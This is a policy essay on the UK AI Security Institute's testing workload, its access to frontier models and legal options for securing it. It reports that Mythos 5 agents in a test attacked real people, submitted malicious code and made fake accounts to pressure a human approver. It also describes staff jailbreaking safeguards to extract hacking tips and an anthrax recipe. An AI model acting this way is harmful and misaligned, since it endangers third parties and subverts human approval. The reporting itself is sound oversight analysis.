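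Tests are getting more expensive. Larger tests use more compute, and hard ones need rare materials. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that he had been asked to build a harder version of a well-known cyber benchmark using serious, undisclosed software flaws. To do it responsibly, he would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or between a tenth and a fifth of CAISI's annual budget. One leading AI company told him its model could instead look for new flaws on the open internet, which would mean testing it on other people's live systems.

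A modest rise in the number of models can sharply reduce the time left for long-range work. For example, a team that has 100 weeks of staff time a year and spends four weeks testing each new model would need 60 weeks to test 15 models, leaving 40 for writing longer tasks, rerunning old models and making forecasts. Testing 22 models would take 88 weeks and leave 12. An increase of less than half in the number of models would therefore cut the time for other work by 70%. Managers find it hard to protect that time because companies set the dates of their releases, while forecasts have no deadline.

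The AI Security Institute (AISI) is better protected than the testers Axios named, who work outside government. It reports priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and it can fund outside researchers from a grants budget of more than £15 million. It also spent five months building its hardest simulated network, and published its trends report a few months before that network was ready. So the squeeze had not stopped AISI's longer-range work by late 2026. A smaller institute, such as CAISI, has much less spare capacity.

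### What would prove crowding out

The most direct proof would be several years of records showing how AISI's staff divide their time between testing models for release and other work. Records of people moving from the Central AI Risk Function to AISI would also help, as would evidence that officials dropped a data series or a risk register update because they needed the staff for a test. None of this seems to be public. The staffing figures from early 2024 cover only one point in time, and showing that testing shrank monitoring would take figures from at least two.

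Other countries offer a rough comparison. The US lost its official data on training compute because President Trump revoked an executive order, not because testing took the money. A 2025 law requires Japan to monitor AI, and the country does little testing of its own. If testing crowds out foresight, Japan should eventually be better than the UK at spotting new dangers early, but the law is too recent to tell.

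One could also look for a surprise that testers missed but a monitoring team would have caught. The speed of progress in cyber-attacks in 2026 isn't a good example, because AISI was already tracking it and still underestimated it in its forecast.

Data on everyday harm would be a better place to look for evidence of crowding out. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a public record of AI harms, which clerks, analysts and regulators could run with few people who know how to test a frontier model. If the UK still has no such record, a shortage of testers can't be the reason, but the demands on ministers' attention might be. A prime minister who has to respond to a new model every few weeks has less reason to ask about small harms that build up slowly.

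## What is the case for testing first, and does it survive losing access?

Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister, defends it by arguing that checking AI companies' work is a job for democratic institutions. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he said in a 2026 interview in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* recalls that when he announced the institute in 2023, critics said it might slow innovation or repeat work the companies already did.

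Sunak's argument is a reason for somebody outside the companies to test their models. But it is equally a reason for outsiders to check the companies' figures on compute and use, so it doesn't show why a government with limited staff should put testing ahead of monitoring. Other defenders of testing have given more specific reasons.

### What only a government can do

The government argued in 2023 that only states have the secret knowledge needed to test for weapons risks. Peter Kyle relied on the same idea when he renamed the institute in 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its scientists were studying whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, and were drawing on the National Cyber Security Centre's knowledge of cyber-attacks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Tackling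 AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would also partner with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

Suppose a past weapons programme failed for years at one step, and the solution is still secret. A university biologist can check whether a model's account of published methods is correct, but only someone with security clearance can check whether its answers reveal the solution. A company therefore can't run that test by itself.

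This is a strong argument for testing in chemistry and biology, but a weaker one for hacking, where many of the most skilled people work in private companies and publish what they find. A US security company helped AISI build its hardest simulated network, and METR measures similar abilities without being part of any government. Much of what AISI published in 2026 was about hacking. It may do more work on weapons than the public sees, but secret knowledge alone justifies a smaller testing programme than the one AISI is known to run.

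The department also argued in 2023 that the institute should do what others could not or would not, which left trend data to groups such as Epoch AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri apply nearly the same rule, that AISI should work where it adds "unique value", but it leads them to look beyond testing before release, because other public bodies and US nonprofits increasingly compete with it. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine models inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In 2023 hardly anyone outside the companies could do that work.

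By the department's own rule, though, government should also collect compute figures, because only government can require developers to report them. It could still put testing first, since Mulani and Whittlestone thought three people could run a voluntary reporting scheme. Compulsory reporting would need a law, and nobody in Britain seems to be pressing for one. The Society for Computers & Law lists ten weaknesses in UK safeguards that MPs identified in November 2026. They include the lack of powers to access models, but none is about compute reports.

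### What testers learn

Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, told the Commons in May 2026 that the government was building "deep capability in Government" through AISI, according to Westminster Brief. In this view, the staff matter as much as their results, because people who have tested many models can judge new claims about models, whoever makes them.

In April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos model was too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. Ministers needed to know whether this was true or just advertising. AISI published its own findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely. It could do this so quickly because it already had the staff and the simulated networks.

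Testing experience is less useful for judging how fast a company is working. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told MPs in December that METR had found Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research explained most of the acceleration. To check that, a government would need people who can read records of experiments, compute and staff time. Former AI researchers could do this. So could some statisticians and economists, but an institute that hired only testers wouldn't have them.

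Ministers also say that testing replaces speculation with evidence. In 2023 a witness with a background in technology investment told MPs that more investment makes AI systems more capable, but that neither officials nor the systems' creators could predict what a system would be able to do in a specific field (UK Parliament). Someone therefore has to test the finished system to find out.

An AISI experiment shows what testing can add. It followed up the 2026 incident in which agents in an AISI test attacked real targets, perhaps believing them fictional. In the worst case, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a human into approving it. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how staff then investigated.

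They gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. It sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. It also mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse.

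The experiment covered one incident and one company's models, and the model worked from a staff-written summary. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that Mythos 5 simply lacked information about its target. Data on compute or use could not have settled that question.

Test results can also limit alarm. After AISI's hardest network test, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Help Net Security.

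Tests can't show how often attackers use these abilities. At the end of November, Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted cyber-attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times). Part of the rise may come from officials looking harder for AI's involvement, but ministers can learn about such a rise only if somebody records the attacks.

### The price of a good relationship

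Kyle said in Munich that the government's work on AI risk was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, made a similar case to MPs in 2026, writing that "trusted relationships" let the institute test models that represent jumps in ability across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Companies have also repaired safeguards after AISI's findings, and might have done so more slowly if an outsider had published the flaws first.

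A government that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid offending them, though, and it may want other things from them too. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, his department also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the UK economy grow. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked what assessment of conflicts of interest officials had made before letting Matt Clifford remain chair of the government research agency ARIA while taking a senior role at Anthropic (UK Parliament). Neither case shows that anyone softened a test result, and Clifford's post was not at AISI.

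AISI's publications suggest that companies don't have a veto over what it publishes. In October 2026 it published the Mythos 5 findings, which embarrassed Anthropic, soon after the company had left it out of testing a newer model. But the public can't see what AISI chose not to publish. In the spring its staff showed a New York Times reporter how they got a chatbot to give a recipe for anthrax, and the newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. This may have kept criminals from choosing the weakest model, but it also meant customers couldn't ask that company what it had done about the problem.

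Once a model is on sale, AISI could add it to a public list of the models it has tested, with the dates of the tests and whether a report followed. Medical researchers similarly register trials so that others can notice when results never appear. The list would reveal few commercial secrets and would show whether AISI publishes less about its closest partners.

### How Britain lost access and regained it

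AISI's early access has always depended on the companies' consent. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* (2024) that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models before release. MPs on the science committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access.

The US government can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including those working inside the United States. It cited an undisclosed national security concern, according to the US *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The Australian Academy of Science complained in its *Submission* to a parliamentary inquiry that researchers and companies in Australia had briefly lost the most advanced models. AISI had Mythos 5 for its tests that summer, so any interruption was short.

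In August, Narayan called Britain's access to frontier models before release "really, really unique" and said only the US shared it (ITPro's *Reports*). He said he would consider regulation to force such testing if circumstances changed, which they did within weeks.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. AISI had not tested it, the first time it had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times first reported this, and de Zoete later confirmed the main fact in a letter to MPs, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at about the same time.

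On 24 September, Politico reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, but OpenAI declined to comment. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, American testers must have finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI received it, or the White House made an exception.

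On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request after Narayan lobbied against it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had worked with the US government and the companies over the previous few weeks to "retain access" before release (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Asked about it that day, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express).

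Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, and the real gap may have been longer or shorter. The gap for Mythos 5.1 had already lasted 41 days when Narayan spoke, and it is unclear whether the White House caused it. LBC links it to the White House's request, but the request became public more than three weeks after the model's launch, and Anthropic has said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations.

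The minister's example doesn't show whether access had fully returned, because Google makes Gemini and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence about OpenAI came on 1 December, when AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off, a version that ordinary customers can't get. The evidence about Anthropic is weaker, because White wrote on 4 December that the company looked forward to continuing its work with AISI but did not say which models the institute had.

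### Working without early access

If the companies stopped sharing unreleased models, AISI could still test the ones they sell. Its automated tests take one to two weeks, so ministers would get the first results a week or two after release instead of shortly before. If ministers cannot stop a release, the delay matters mainly because hospitals and power companies would have less time to fix their systems.

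Losing the version without safeguards would do more damage, because testers couldn't tell a refusal from a lack of ability. They can try to get past the safeguards, as AISI's staff did in the spring of 2026, when they needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. But a forced answer may be less capable than one the model would give without safeguards, and six hours is a lot of time when a test covers hundreds of tasks. Testers might therefore underestimate the most dangerous abilities. They couldn't test a model like Mythos 5.1 at all, because they couldn't buy it.

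Open-weight models are a safer fallback, since nobody can withdraw a model once staff have downloaded it. Staff can also use these models' lag behind closed models on cyber tasks to estimate roughly what the closed models can do. At AISI's February rate, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so a lag of four to seven months is between 0.9 and 1.5 doublings. If the best open-weight model can complete two-hour cyber tasks, the best closed model should manage tasks of about 3.6 to 5.6 hours.

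That estimate gets less reliable as time passes. AISI has to test closed models too to measure the gap, so if companies withheld their best ones for a year, staff would be using a measurement that was a year old. The estimate would also miss any sudden jump, such as the one Mythos Preview made in the spring. It still gives ministers a range to plan with.

Allies could help, but according to Narayan only the United States had similar access, and in September it reportedly wanted Britain to wait. American testers could share their results, but CAISI keeps most of its tests of American models private, so British officials would have trouble checking what it told them.

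An institute that lost access to models and spent more on trend monitoring would still depend on companies for much of its information. METR's finding about Anthropic's research speed, for example, is trend data directly relevant to the warning AISI's directors gave Burnham about AI building its own successors. Anthropic removed parts of METR's report before publication. White told MPs that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons business committee, replied the same day asking for the full version in confidence by 11 December.

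Still, monitoring would lose less than testing if the companies stopped cooperating, because satellite images, chip sales and surveys don't depend on a developer's permission. If a developer refuses access to an unreleased model, testers have almost nothing to work with.

### Legal access, embedded evaluators and shared results

The MPs' proposed AI Safety and Security Bill would let a new regulator require independent checks of developers' safety claims and pause high-risk training and testing. It would apply while companies develop a model as well as when they deploy it. Such a law would protect Britain against a company that simply changed its mind about voluntary testing.

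A British law requiring access would be much weaker against a request from Washington. Suppose the law required OpenAI to give AISI each model three weeks before selling it in the UK, and the White House told the company to wait. OpenAI could obey both governments by delaying the British launch. AISI would eventually test the model, but British customers would get it late, and ministers would be under pressure to waive the rule. If a company offered a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, a rule tied to British sales wouldn't apply. The EU's powers have the same limit, although a company would lose more by staying out of the larger European market.

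Compulsion might also reduce goodwill. AISI learns more from its tests when a developer's engineers explain how the model works, and a company that cooperates only because it must can hand over a model without explaining anything. Keeping the regulator separate from AISI, as the MPs propose, would help, but companies would know that the regulator could use AISI's findings against them, so they might be as guarded with AISI as with the regulator.

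Ministers have moved slowly towards legislation. In July 2025 the junior minister Feryal Clark was asked whether AISI would have statutory powers. She replied, in a written answer on the AI Security Institute, that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems where people use them. By September 2026 Narayan (2026) was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. He later promised in a speech to legislate wherever necessary, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

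Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company, can see more than a government tester with two weeks' access. OpenAI has promised its four groups of embedded evaluators access to saved versions of models, source code, training data and its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research will look for signs that models might covertly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

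This arrangement deals with METR's complaint that tests just before release come too late. But it still depends on OpenAI's goodwill, since OpenAI chose the evaluators and decides what each of them needs. The findings of the fourth group, Goodfire, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although OpenAI says it will publish them. The redactions at Anthropic show that deep access doesn't guarantee that the public, or even a parliamentary committee, will see the findings. The four groups also can't use the classified knowledge that was the best reason for government testing.

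AISI could ask for the same access for its own cleared staff. It has had something similar. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. If a law set a minimum, AISI would know what access it could count on in a dispute, even if the companies volunteered more.

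Another option is to let American testers go first and then share the model or the results. The White House said its request was meant to make US systems secure before other countries received the models. A British government could accept that if the delay were short and fixed. If a company allows three weeks for testing and the Americans take the first two, AISI has one week left, enough only for its quickest automated tests. If companies gave both institutes access at the same time, neither would lose testing time, and they could compare results as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024.

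AISI has something to offer in return. Testers in other countries, including the US, already use Inspect, its free evaluation software, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other governments (Prime Minister's Office). Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to work on verification too, meaning technical ways to check claims about AI. They think Britain is well placed to act as an honest broker because AISI belongs to neither AI superpower. Better verification tools would help monitors as well as testers, and staff could develop many of them on open-weight models without waiting for a company to send its newest model.
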